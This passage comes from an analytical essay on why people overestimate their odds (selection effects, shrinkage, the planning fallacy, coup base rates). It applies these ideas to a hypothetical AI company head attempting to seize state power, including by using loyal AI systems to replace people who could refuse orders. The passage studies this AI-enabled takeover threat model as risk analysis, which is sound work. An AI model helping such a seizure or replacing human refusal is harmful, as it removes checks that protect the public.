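Relying on the same evidence makes outliers rarer, since the leaders then tend to be right or wrong together. A shared bias is much more dangerous. If it doubles the odds in the example from 1:9 to 2:9, the typical estimate rises only from 10% to 18%, still below the threshold. But every leader is then closer to acting, and a fairly ordinary error is enough to push one of them past the threshold.

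Pooling their estimates would help the leaders more than reading the same reports. If the five leaders had no shared bias, averaged their log-odds and acted only on the result, the chance of going ahead would fall below 1%. With the shared bias, it would be about 18%, because averaging cancels individual errors but not shared ones. However, a leader planning to seize power could hardly reveal his estimate to his rivals, so he couldn't average it with theirs.

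Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person ask what the step would be worth if he were the most optimistic member of the group, and require a higher estimate before acting. In their model, where the noise in each judgement is as large as the real variation between initiatives, a person who alone can act should do so on any positive estimate. With two people able to act, each should wait for an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least 1. A leader who noticed that nobody else had tried would have a similar reason to lower his estimate, though a weaker one if he thought the others had held back out of conscience or because their systems were worse.

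Bostrom and colleagues also propose deferring to laws and other institutions that already restrain people from acting alone. They concede that some historical cases are awkward for this proposal, such as that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasizes this concession. But others could dispute Ellsberg's leak and decide how to respond, whereas someone who took lasting control of a state could stop people from doing so.

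### Discounting a high estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a *prior*, what one would have believed before looking at the details. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls extreme estimates towards the prior. It formally combines the outside view with the inside view.

Suppose each of the five leaders knows that ventures of this kind typically have a 10% chance of success, and that their chances vary with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. This prior is as reliable as his own estimate, so he should settle halfway between the two in log-odds. A leader who first estimated 26% would revise it to 17% and decide not to act. To end up above 25%, he would have to start above 50%. The chance of a given leader doing so is about 1.4%, and the chance that at least one of the five does is about 7%.

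Shrinkage makes people miss some good opportunities. Under the same rule, leaders would take up a venture with a supported probability of 40% only 34% of the time, compared with 76% without the rule. Regularly passing up such ventures could be expensive for a business, but a leader who passed up an attempt to seize power would be the only one to lose anything.

The prior is hard to find. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that such analyses are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when selection is at work. In the example the prior happened to be correct. Suppose instead that a leader based his prior on his own career and believed that his bold projects succeed half the time. Even if he had read the evidence perfectly and estimated 10%, shrinking that estimate halfway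 towards 50% in log-odds would produce an overestimate of 25%, right at the threshold.

### What past success shows

A leader might defend a prior like that by pointing out that he has already succeeded at something most people thought would fail. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang examined this kind of evidence in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using Wall Street Journal surveys in which economists forecast figures such as inflation and interest rates. The forecaster with the most correct predictions of outcomes far from the consensus had the worst overall record.

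The reason is again selection. If a boom comes one year in twenty, a forecaster who weighs the evidence carefully will seldom predict it, while one who overreacts to every hopeful sign may predict it every year. When the boom arrives, people who have forgotten the nineteen wrong predictions will credit the second forecaster with unusual foresight.

Founding a company that most people expect to fail is a similar prediction. Suppose careful founders would try a venture with a 10% chance of success one time in twenty, while reckless founders would try it half the time. If the two types are equally common and equally good at running a company, one in ten attempts succeeds in either group, and successful reckless founders outnumber successful careful ones ten to one. In this example, we learn nothing about a founder's judgement from his success that we couldn't already learn from his decision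 to try.

Real founders differ in ability, and careful ones may choose better ventures, so a big success is usually some evidence of skill. But it is better evidence that a founder can build a company than that he can estimate odds. To judge how well he estimates odds, one would need all of his forecasts, including the dull ones and those that failed. This matters because boards and investors give more power to people who have already won big, without necessarily checking how many of them had simply been too optimistic.

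### Why overconfidence persists

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler offered an explanation of why overconfidence survives even if it leads to bad decisions. In their model, two rivals each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both suffer losses, and the stronger takes the prize. Neither knows exactly how strong the other is, and each claims the prize whenever he believes he is the stronger. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence is advantageous when the prize is large enough relative to the losses from fighting.

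Suppose a prize is worth 10 and each fighter loses 1 by fighting for it. Someone with a 20% chance of winning gains 2 on average from the prize and loses 1 from fighting, so he should claim it. But a player who judges himself accurately and claims only when he thinks he is stronger would back down. An overconfident player claims more often, wins some of these fights and gets other prizes without a fight when his rival gives way.

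The benefit depends on that rule of thumb. A player who knew his odds and weighed the expected gain against the expected loss would also claim at 20%, without deceiving himself, and would avoid claims not worth making. So the model may explain why people tend to overrate themselves, but it gives a leader who can do the calculation no reason to prefer an inflated estimate.

It also fits a seizure attempt poorly because natural selection works on averages over many individuals and many contests. In the example above, a player who loses a fight is set back by 1 and carries on, but a leader who failed to take over a state would not get another chance. The prize would be enormous, so it could look large to him relative to the possible loss, but a tendency that is beneficial on average across a population can still ruin a person who acts on it. The overconfident player also wins prizes without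 a fight when rivals back down, which a government defending its own existence has little reason to do.

Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) found a different benefit in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*. They model entrepreneurs who search for a good idea, pay for as long as they search, and can stop at any time. All face the same technology, and each entrepreneur's current project is as likely to get worse as to get better. Each believes their own project tends to improve, knows the others believe the same about theirs, and thinks the others are wrong. They care about both the quality of what they find and how they rank against each other.

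In this model, an entrepreneur gives up when the current project falls too far below the best so far. More optimistic entrepreneurs tolerate larger setbacks, so they search longer and end up with better discoveries. The gains are largest at the top of the distribution, which increases inequality. Howes and colleagues also found that, across 50 countries, people's belief that they could start a business was strongly associated with how common entrepreneurship was, while their fear of failure was not. These are correlations between countries, but they suggest that founders differ from other people more in how they see their prospects than in how much they enjoy risk.

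Society may gain from a searcher's optimism even though the searcher loses. The paper's formulas imply that if optimism makes a lone searcher who doesn't care about rank tolerate setbacks 50% larger than is best, the average quality of the best find also rises by 50%. However, the search takes two and a quarter times as long, which leaves the searcher a quarter worse off overall than an accurate one.

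The benefit also depends on Howes and colleagues' assumption that entrepreneurs can always return to the best option they have found, so they lose only time and money if they are unlucky. A seizure attempt violates this assumption, because a leader who had openly moved against a state could not abandon the attempt and go back to running his company.

The model fits the planning stage better, when a leader can still drop an idea quietly and keep the most promising one in reserve. An optimistic leader would keep looking for plans after others had given up. But the entrepreneurs in the model know exactly how good their best find is, while the leader would have only estimates. The more plans he considered, the more likely his favourite would be to look good because of an error in his estimate.

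## How forecasts go wrong when the plan is for something new

In the example of the five leaders, the estimates behind an attempt were too high only because the leaders who guessed low did nothing. Real forecasts are often too optimistic even before any such selection. When people forecast a task from their plan for it, they tend to expect it to take less time, money and trouble than similar tasks have taken, even if they know how those tasks went. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy*.

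Suppose a woman plans to renovate her kitchen. She pictures the old cupboards coming out, the plumber moving the pipes, the tiler working for two days and the new cupboards going in. The time she has allowed for each stage looks feasible, so she adds up the days. Her total leaves out how long her neighbours' renovations took, because she considered only the stages of her own plan, and the rotten floor under the sink, because she hasn't seen it yet. Every stage she imagined may be realistic, but her forecast assumes that nothing unplanned will happen, and a renovation can run late in many more ways than it can finish early.

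### What people think about while they forecast

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 Canadian psychology students in their final semester when they would hand in their honours theses. They also asked each student for a best-case date, assuming no trouble at all, and a worst-case date, assuming trouble at every turn.

| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished in that time |
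|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |

The students who finished took 55.5 days on average, and four others had still not finished two semesters later. Most surprisingly, only about half the students met their worst-case forecasts, though nearly everyone should meet a date that allows for everything going wrong. When asked to imagine trouble, they imagined too little of it.

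Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and result. Their forecasts therefore had good resolution despite poor calibration, whereas the founders' forecasts of their firms' survival were poor on both.

Buehler and colleagues had other students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of the students' thoughts were about the plan and how the work would progress, 7% were about their own past experience, and only 3% were about things that might go wrong.

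Most of these students could recall missing such a date before. But they attributed their own lateness to temporary and specific causes more than they did a friend's. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who takes work home for the weekend, doesn't finish it, and blames a visit from the in-laws. The in-laws are away this weekend, so the academic expects to finish everything. The explanation may be true, but it doesn't help much with forecasting, because the next interruption will probably be something else.

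In another experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, which was about a day before. A third group recalled this too, then described how they could plausibly finish this assignment at their usual time. In the first two groups, 29% and 38% finished by their predicted date, a difference small enough to be chance. In the third group, 60% did, and the group's average forecast of 7.0 days matched its average result.

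So the students had to work out how the past might repeat itself, not just remember it. Even then, their individual forecasts missed by roughly two days, about as much as everyone else's, but they were now too late as often as too early. A leader trying to correct an estimate this way would have a harder job than the students, because he has no earlier attempts of his own to seize power that he could connect with the present one.

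### Kahneman's textbook

An expert can know how similar projects turned out and still not use that knowledge in a forecast. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recounts assembling a team in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would take to finish. The estimates centred on two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

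Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Yet minutes earlier, Fox had also estimated around two years for this team, without connecting that forecast to what he knew of the others.

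After a short discussion, the team carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had left the team and the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it.

Fox's figures closely matched the result, but Kahneman says this was surely a fluke, and Fox was working from memory, so the story is weak evidence that the outside view is accurate. It is better evidence that an inside view can leave out the chance of failure. The team had never considered that it might fail, so its forecast of "about two years" did not account for a 40% chance that there would be no book at all.

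### Multiplying the steps

A person can make the same omission when estimating a probability. Suppose a plan has eight necessary steps, each with a 90% chance of working. The chance that all eight work is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. If each step has an 80% chance, the plan has a 17% chance. A planner who examines the steps one at a time sees that each is likely to work and can easily conclude that the whole plan is too. For the plan to have a 90% chance, each step would need a chance of nearly 99%.

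Small errors also compound. In an eight-step plan, someone who gives each step a 90% chance when the evidence supports 80% overestimates the plan's chance of success by a factor of about two and a half. If the planner has overlooked a ninth step with even odds, the true chance is half what it seemed, or about 22% if the other steps each have a 90% chance and 8% if they each have an 80% chance.

A forecast can be wrong because it leaves out problems that are each unlikely. Kahneman blames his team's delay on divorces, illnesses and crises in coordinating with bureaucracies. He observes that most of the ways a plan can fail are too improbable to anticipate, but that something will probably go wrong in a big project. If a plan is exposed to a hundred unrelated mishaps, each with a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 63%.

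The arithmetic is correct only if each figure is *conditional*, meaning the chance that a step works given that all the earlier ones have worked. This can be higher than the step's chance taken alone. For example, a restaurant owner whose business plan has persuaded a bank will probably persuade a landlord too. The conditional chance can also be lower, as when a shop wins customers by cutting its prices and its rival responds. In a seizure attempt, each success might strengthen the leader, but it might also alert the people who would stop him, so he couldn't assume that later steps get easier.

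When a plan's steps depend on the same thing, the plan is more likely to succeed than multiplying their separate chances suggests. Suppose all eight steps rely on one piece of technology. If it works well, each step has a 99% chance of success, and if it works badly, each has an 81% chance. The two cases are equally likely, so any single step has a 90% chance, as before. But the chance that all eight succeed is now 55%, because the failures tend to happen together. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the plan would have a 90% chance.

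The drawback is that the forecast then depends on a single judgement. In the same example, a planner who is 90% sure that the technology works well, when the evidence supports only 50%, will put the plan's chance of success at 85% instead of 55%. A leader's estimate would probably have this weakness, since so many of his steps would depend on how capable and reliable his company's AI is.

Multiplying can also make a plan look worse than it is. If we divide the same plan into sixteen steps and give each a reasonable-sounding 90%, its calculated chance of success falls to 19%, although the plan hasn't changed. And if planners can fix half the failures at each of the original eight steps, each step's chance of success rises to 95% and the plan's to 66%. We can't work out from the arithmetic alone how often plans for new things fail, so we need to look at some that people have carried out.

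### Plants that nobody had built before

In the 1970s, estimates of the cost of making liquid fuel from coal and shale kept rising, and the US Department of Energy asked RAND, a research organization, to find out why. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981), Merrow, Phillips and Myers collected detailed records on 44 North American plants from 34 chemical, oil and mineral companies. Most of the plants used some technology that nobody had used commercially before, and a few were standard plants for comparison. The cost analysis covers 106 estimates for 40 of the 44 plants.

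| When the firm made the estimate | Margin of error that firms usually assumed | Average estimate as a share of actual cost | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | ±40% | 49% | 7 |
| Second stage | ±30% | 62% | 18 |
| Third stage | ±20% | 78% | 30 |
| Fourth stage | ±10% | 83% | 27 |
| Latest | ±5% | 93% | 24 |

The earliest average comes from only seven estimates, but the averages improve steadily from stage to stage. These figures already exclude the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the owner wanted built, so bad luck doesn't explain the shortfall. Merrow and colleagues calculate that all of these together accounted for only about a quarter of the average underestimate.

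The table doesn't isolate novelty, though, because early estimates are poor for any building. Nobody has examined the soil yet or worked out where the pipes will go. To separate the causes, Merrow and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. Their equation predicts the estimate as a fraction of the actual cost:

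Estimate ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297*N* − 0.02125*I* − 0.01137*S* + 0.00111*C* − 0.04011*D*

*N* is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes to technology unproven in commercial use. *I* is how much trouble the engineers had with impurities during development, from 0 to 5. *S* is the number of connected steps in the process. *C* is the percentage of three minor items, such as land, that the estimate included, which probably indicates how detailed it was. *D* is how poorly defined the project was, from 2 for a fully engineered plant on a known site to 8 for one with no site or engineering. If the process is still in research and development, the coefficient on *D* becomes 0.06361, so poor definition has a larger effect.

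Suppose two firms each estimate that a plant will cost $100 million. Both plants have six steps, moderate trouble with impurities and a vaguely defined site. The first uses a process still in development, with 60% of the cost in unproven technology. The second uses only proven technology.

| Factor | New process | Proven process |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.122 | 1.122 |
| Unproven technology (60% or none) | −0.178 | 0 |
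| Impurities (2 out of 5) | −0.043 | −0.043 |
| Steps (6) | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Items included (one of three) | +0.037 | +0.037 |
| Poor definition (6 on the scale) | −0.382 | −0.241 |
| Predicted estimate ÷ actual cost | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The equation predicts that the first plant will cost about $205 million and the second about $124 million. If the firms do most of the site and engineering work before estimating again, so that *D* falls to 3, and the new process has left development by then, their estimates should improve to cover 75% of the first plant's cost and 93% of the second's. Planning on paper can't remove the remaining gap, which comes from the unproven technology.

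The equation explains 83% of the variation in the estimates' accuracy. That figure probably overstates how well it predicts, because Merrow and colleagues chose its terms after trying many others on the same 40 plants. They warn against treating the coefficients as exact for any other project, and the plants are about half a century old. Still, the study is one of the few attempts to measure how novelty itself affects a forecast.

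The same records show how well 43 of the plants worked once they were built. Firms usually assumed that a plant would produce 85% to 95% of what its design allowed. In the second six months after start-up, 22 of the 43 plants produced less than 85%. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, and those with at least one new step averaged 66%.

The number of new steps mattered most here, much more than the share of the money spent on them. Merrow and colleagues think this is because the steps form a chain, so the failure of one major unit can stop the whole plant, however cheap that unit was. The total number of steps made no difference once they had accounted for the new ones. This helps with the problem that a plan can be divided into arbitrarily many steps. A chain of steps that people have carried out many times may be quite safe at any length, so a planner should mainly count the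 steps that nobody has tried.

The position of a new step probably matters too. If the first of ten steps is new, engineers' figures for the other nine rest on an assumption about how it will behave, whereas if only the last is new, they can calculate what will flow into it from experience with the earlier steps. Plants performed much worse when engineers had to derive the flows of heat and material from theory rather than take them from earlier plants.

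Forethought fears that a leader could use loyal AI systems to replace people who could refuse. This could remove some steps at which his plan might fail, but each system doing such a job for the first time would be an untested step. A leader who counted only the removed steps would overestimate his chances.

Merrow and colleagues found no improvement over the roughly twelve years their plants covered, even though the firms were large and their mistakes expensive. Many firms didn't keep the records that would have shown the pattern. When a project went badly, investigators would often find the immediate cause, fix it, and conclude that it wouldn't happen again. They were usually right about that cause, but something similar would go wrong in the next plant. Like the academic with the in-laws, they had explained each failure too specifically to learn anything about the next project.

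### Projects that only seem unique

Some projects really are new, but people also tend to see their projects as more unlike others than they are, which researchers call *uniqueness bias*. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers usually treat problems as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past, which inflates their forecasts. They thought the same habit also makes people too cautious, because people who consider each gamble separately forget that luck evens out over many of them. This caution can offset an inflated forecast, so the forecast doesn't always lead to a rash decision. However, an attempt to seize power would be a single enormous gamble, with no others to even out the luck, so a leader would have good reason to be cautious even without this bias.

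In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) tested whether projects do worse when their managers believe they are unique. They asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others, then compared the ratings with the projects' records. Each extra point was associated with about five more percentage points of cost overrun, with a plausible range of one to nine. The risk of an extreme overrun (76% or more) was about 1% for projects rated one and 37% for projects rated ten.

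The managers who thought their projects were unique were usually wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked the 59 projects that scored seven or higher for uniqueness and found a precedent for every one in the same organization or industry. One manager gave the highest possible score to installing a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic. His company already ran the same package in nearly 1,000 other places, but he was thinking only of his own country.

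Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data can't establish that seeing a project as unique causes overruns. The researchers favour this explanation, on the grounds that managers who feel unique don't learn from others. But they interviewed the managers after the projects had ended, and a manager whose project went far over budget has an obvious reason to remember it as unlike any other. The projects that seemed unique also tended to have more unknowns in the design and requirements that kept shifting, which could cause both the overruns and the sense of uniqueness. Those characteristics did not help to predict extreme overruns once the researchers had accounted for perceived uniqueness, but a manager's overall rating may have been a better measure of the project's difficulty than the separate questions were.

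The other results also count slightly against the theory. A manager who ignores other projects should misjudge the schedule as well as the cost, but perceived uniqueness was not significantly linked to delay among the 108 projects with schedule data. It was not significantly linked to shortfalls in benefits either, although only 38 projects had the necessary data.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and doubt that truly unique projects exist. They point out that even NASA's leaders objected to people who saw the Apollo moon landings as exceptional, since the basic knowledge and technology already existed. Whether a project seems unique depends partly on how it is described, because almost anything has a precedent if described broadly enough. The plants RAND studied had precedents in other chemical plants, but their new parts still caused a great deal of trouble. Even if a leader is right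 that nobody has done what he is planning, he can learn from earlier cases.

A Swedish official once asked Bent Flyvbjerg how far the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations might exceed the estimate. Flyvbjerg declined to help because hardly anyone had done such a thing. The official suggested using the overruns on roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, since a decades-long job that few people had tried could hardly be less risky than building a road. Sweden adopted the method. The same reasoning could put an upper limit on the odds that an attempt to seize power succeeds, provided people can agree on something easier that has been tried often enough to estimate its success rate.

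### Hard tasks, easy tasks and short ones

People sometimes underestimate themselves. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy, some medium and some hard. On the easy quizzes the students scored 8.9 on average and afterwards thought they had scored 8.6. On the hard ones they scored 0.7 and thought they had scored 1.5, but they underestimated their score relative to another participant's by about 1.4 points.

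When the students forecast their scores before each quiz, they were in a position closer to a leader's. They did not yet know how hard the quiz would be, and on average they expected to get 5.4 questions right. For a hard quiz, a forecast of 5.4 is nearly five points too high, while the estimate they made after taking it was only 0.8 too high. Most of the error came from not knowing that the quiz was hard, and most of it disappeared once they had taken it. They were also much too sure of their early forecasts. The ranges they gave with 90% confidence contained the right score 55% of the time before the quiz and 86% of the time just after it.

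A leader presumably knows that taking over a state is hard, but he may not know which parts are hard, and he can't rehearse the whole attempt to find out.

Moore and Healy also cite studies in which people overestimated how long short tasks would take. This fits their theory, since a short task is an easy one, and it means the planning fallacy doesn't apply to all forecasts. In a plan whose steps must all succeed, too much pessimism about the easy steps doesn't necessarily cancel out too much optimism about the hard ones. Suppose a planner gives each of eight steps a 90% chance, when seven of them really have a 95% chance and the other has 30%. He is too pessimistic about seven of the steps, but he still puts the plan's chance of success at 43% when it is really 21%.

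### From late and over budget to unsuccessful

Most of this evidence is about time and money, but a leader deciding whether to attempt a seizure of power needs to estimate the probability of success. A plant that costs twice its estimate is not necessarily half as likely to succeed as its owners expected. Most of the students eventually handed in their theses, and a plant that runs at two-thirds of capacity still makes something to sell.

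A project that has to meet a deadline fails if it is late. For three groups of forecasts, Buehler and colleagues asked students how certain they were that they would finish by the time they had predicted.

| Task | Average stated certainty | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework planned for the next week | 74% | 37% |
| Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 70% | 43% |
| Coursework planned for the next two weeks | 84% | 44% |

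These figures compare a stated chance of success with the actual success rate, so they are more relevant to a leader's decision than forecast errors measured in days. Like the small-business owners predicting whether they would win a reward, the students were far too confident about a clearly defined task. The gap between their confidence and their success rate again mixes overestimation with overprecision. Nothing terrible happened to students who missed their own dates, so some may not have tried very hard to meet them.

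An overrun lowers the chance of success more when a plan has less slack. RAND's earliest estimates averaged 49% of the actual cost, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If such errors follow a bell curve, a firm that could afford one and a half times its estimate would have enough money about 22% of the time, compared with about 48% for a firm that could afford twice its estimate. A seizure attempt would probably have little slack, because any delay would give other people more time to notice and respond, so a timing error could do much more harm to it than to a thesis.

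*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2021) argues that planners of large projects often understate costs deliberately, because a realistic figure would never win approval. A consultant told Flyvbjerg that he had once asked an engineer why the cost estimates were always too low, and the engineer replied that nothing would get built if they gave the true costs. Kahneman at first put more weight on sincere optimism, but after a published debate and several meetings, he and Flyvbjerg agreed that optimism and deception both matter, and that deception matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise.

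The forecasts for railways and opera houses, like founders' public predictions, may have been deceptive, which is a good reason not to apply those projects' overruns to a leader's private estimate. Possible deception is a weaker objection to the other evidence. The students had no funding to win, and their forecasts were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check them. Merrow and colleagues excluded the estimates that managers had sent back for being too high. Those estimates were even further from the actual cost after the estimators reduced them.

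A bigger limitation is that RAND studied only plants that firms had built, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted only completed projects. Both studies leave out abandoned ventures, so neither can show how often new things fail outright. The studies may also understate overruns, if the worst projects were the ones that never finished. Fox could estimate a failure rate, roughly 40%, only because he remembered the teams that had never produced a book.

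## What odds the record supports for an act without precedent

Sweden used the overruns on roads and railways as a minimum for its nuclear project because building a road is easier. The easier, more familiar counterpart to a company head's attempt to seize power might be a coup by army officers, who start with troops under their command. Such coups succeed about half the time. If the company head's task is harder, his chance of success should be below one half, and he is overestimating if he puts it at 80%. But some researchers think advanced AI could make his task easier than the officers', in which case the comparison fails.

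### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced a list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, and Powell still updates it on his website. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of government. They count it as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. A recent entry is an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), soldiers fought forces loyal to the military government for several hours before the defence ministry announced that it was back in control.

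The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a larger register kept at the University of Illinois, also lists conspiracies that never became attempts.

A leader already in office can also seize power, for example by closing parliament or refusing to leave. Political scientists call this a *self-coup* or *autocoup*, but they disagree about what counts as one. Zhu, in *coups and autocoups*, includes attempts to stay in office beyond the original limit, even through constitutional amendments. John Chin and Joe Wright, in Asia Times in December 2024, count only illegal moves by democratically elected leaders.

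| What the list counts | Period | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts (Powell and Thyne) | 1950 to October 2024 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Coup attempts (Cline Center) | 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| The same attempts plus conspiracies (Cline Center) | 1945 to early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |
| Leaders overstaying their term (Zhu) | 1945 to 2023 | 83 | 64 | 77% |
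| Self-coups by elected leaders (Asia Times) | 1945 to 2024 | 46 | Not given | Over 80% |

The totals in the first row come from *coups and regimes*, a paper on what makes coups likely. Powell expects to revise the data substantially soon. The rate of about one half still looks fairly solid, since Timoneda reports a similar rate from another dataset. The number of self-coups is less certain. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counts 147 between 1950 and 2022 and describes large discrepancies among earlier lists.

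### Why a general's odds are not a company head's

A seizure attempt, as defined here, aims at lasting control, but a coup counts as a success if the plotters hold power for a week. The success rate in a table of coups therefore overstates the chance of staying in power. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it eventually handed power back, and such a table would still record that coup as a success.

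Powell and Thyne's definition also excludes the head of a company, because he doesn't belong to the state. Even among the people it includes, those without a military command rarely lead a coup. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020, and civilians led only a small number. Davidson could think of American companies that had arranged coups in poor countries, most famously a fruit company, but no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a state. He and Filan also discussed Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary company, who had thousands of armed men, unlike the head of an AI company. Prigozhin began a march towards Moscow in 2023 and then gave up.

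The lists also omit many failures. Counting the conspiracies that the Cline Center knows about lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. If governments had stopped an equal number of conspiracies that no one recorded, the rate would be 33%. Plots that people chose to abandon should stay out of the calculation, because the plotters lost nothing. But a leader who could be discovered while still preparing should count discovery as a way to fail.

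Plotters also choose their moments. *coups and regimes* compares the 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) and finds an attempt in only about 4% of them. Because attempts are rare but often succeed, the paper infers that plotters weigh their prospects carefully and act when these look good. If so, someone who acts when prospects look poor should expect worse odds than the past success rate suggests.

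An officer planning a coup has to persuade other officers to risk their lives with him, so a plot that looks hopeless to most of them will seldom begin. This screening probably raises the success rate, though about half of the recorded attempts still failed. A leader who relied on AI systems instead of people might need to convince only himself, and his attempt would then lack the screening that most recorded attempts went through.

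Self-coups are an even less suitable comparison, because the head of an AI company would start with no control of the state. Zhu attributes their high success rate to incumbents' existing advantages, which include the state's resources, influence over judges and security services, time to win support, and often a legal pretext. The rate also varies greatly with the method. All ten leaders who removed their term limits succeeded, while all three who refused to accept an election result failed. Zhu concludes that success depends more on how much of the state a leader already controls than on how flagrantly he breaks the rules.

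### The record in established democracies

Most of these cases come from countries quite unlike those where the leading AI companies operate. Timoneda notes that nearly three-quarters of coup attempts took place in dictatorships. Lawfare, reviewing the political scientist Naunihal Singh's work on coups, reports that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% in Latin America had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000.

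Hardly anyone attempts a coup in a mature democracy, so the near-absence of coups there doesn't prove that they would fail. If plotters generally act when their chances look good, the lack of attempts suggests that few people with the means to try have liked their chances. But it could equally reflect officers who think a coup would be wrong, or ambitious people who find it easier to run for office. The record is therefore decent evidence that the odds have been poor, but it can't be used to determine whether they were 1% or 15%.

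The few recent cases all involve presidents. Both Zhu and the Asia Times article treat Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 US election as a failed attempt. In South Korea, a democracy since 1987, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The German research institute GIGA (2025) reports that planning began as early as March and that Yoon had put loyal officers in key posts. Citizens blocked the soldiers, some of whom stalled or refused orders. The 190 lawmakers who voted all opposed him, and he gave up after six hours.

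Yoon's failure is mildly reassuring about company heads, since he had far more formal power than any of them has. But according to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have worked, so his failure doesn't show that he had no chance. Davidson also points to Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders gradually removed the checks on their power. By 2020, most observers considered it authoritarian. The record in established democracies could be one success in three attempts if slow takeovers count, or none in two if they don't.

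### When the most relevant class is empty

These difficulties are examples of the *reference-class problem*. Any event belongs to many classes with different success rates, and nothing about the event determines which one to use. Since 1950, plotters in Venezuela have failed in all 13 attempts on Powell and Thyne's list, while plotters in Haiti have succeeded in 9 of 13. A Venezuelan colonel could put his chance at zero based on his country's record, or at one half based on the world's. He would get other answers if he counted only attempts led by colonels, or only those made in years of high inflation.

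The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the difficulty of choosing how to describe a case affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency. The exceptions are accounts that constrain a person's beliefs too little to offer guidance. On his view, the basic quantity is a probability *given* some description of the case. A forecaster can then state the chance of success given that the plotter commands troops, or given that he does not, but should not expect a single correct figure independent of any description.

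Forecasters balance how relevant past cases are against how many there are. Coups in general supply hundreds of cases, but these differ from the leader's in important ways. A class of AI company heads who tried to take over an established democracy would be highly relevant, but it contains no cases. Someone with a strong uniqueness bias will keep narrowing the class until no cases are left to constrain his estimate.

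The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating chances from a short record. It assumes that, before seeing any results, we consider every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Each result then makes some rates more plausible and others less so, and the average of the rates, weighted by their plausibility, is the estimate for the next trial:

Chance of success = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

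After one failure, the estimate is 1/3. For the Venezuelan colonel, with no successes in 13 trials, it is 1/15, or about 7%, which is more sensible than zero. But with no trials, the estimate is 1/2.

With no trials, the rule's estimate of one half is just the midpoint of the range it assumed at the start, so it gives a leader no reason to think he has an even chance. After 500 successes in 1,000 trials, the estimate would also be one half, but he could be 95% sure that the true rate lay between about 47% and 53%. With no trials, the 95% range is 2.5% to 97.5%.

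The 50% estimate also depends on how one describes the attempt, and can change without any new evidence. If there are three possible outcomes (failure, brief success and lasting success), the corresponding rule gives each about 33%. If the plan has four untried steps that must all work, and we apply the rule to each separately, the plan's chance is 1/16, or about 6%.

The few cases from established democracies hardly help. No successes in two attempts would give an estimated 25% chance of success, and one in three would give 40%. It would take about 18 failures without a success to bring the estimate down to 5%. To improve the estimate, we have to ask why attempts have failed and whether the same causes would still be present.

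### What changes if AI replaces the people who refuse

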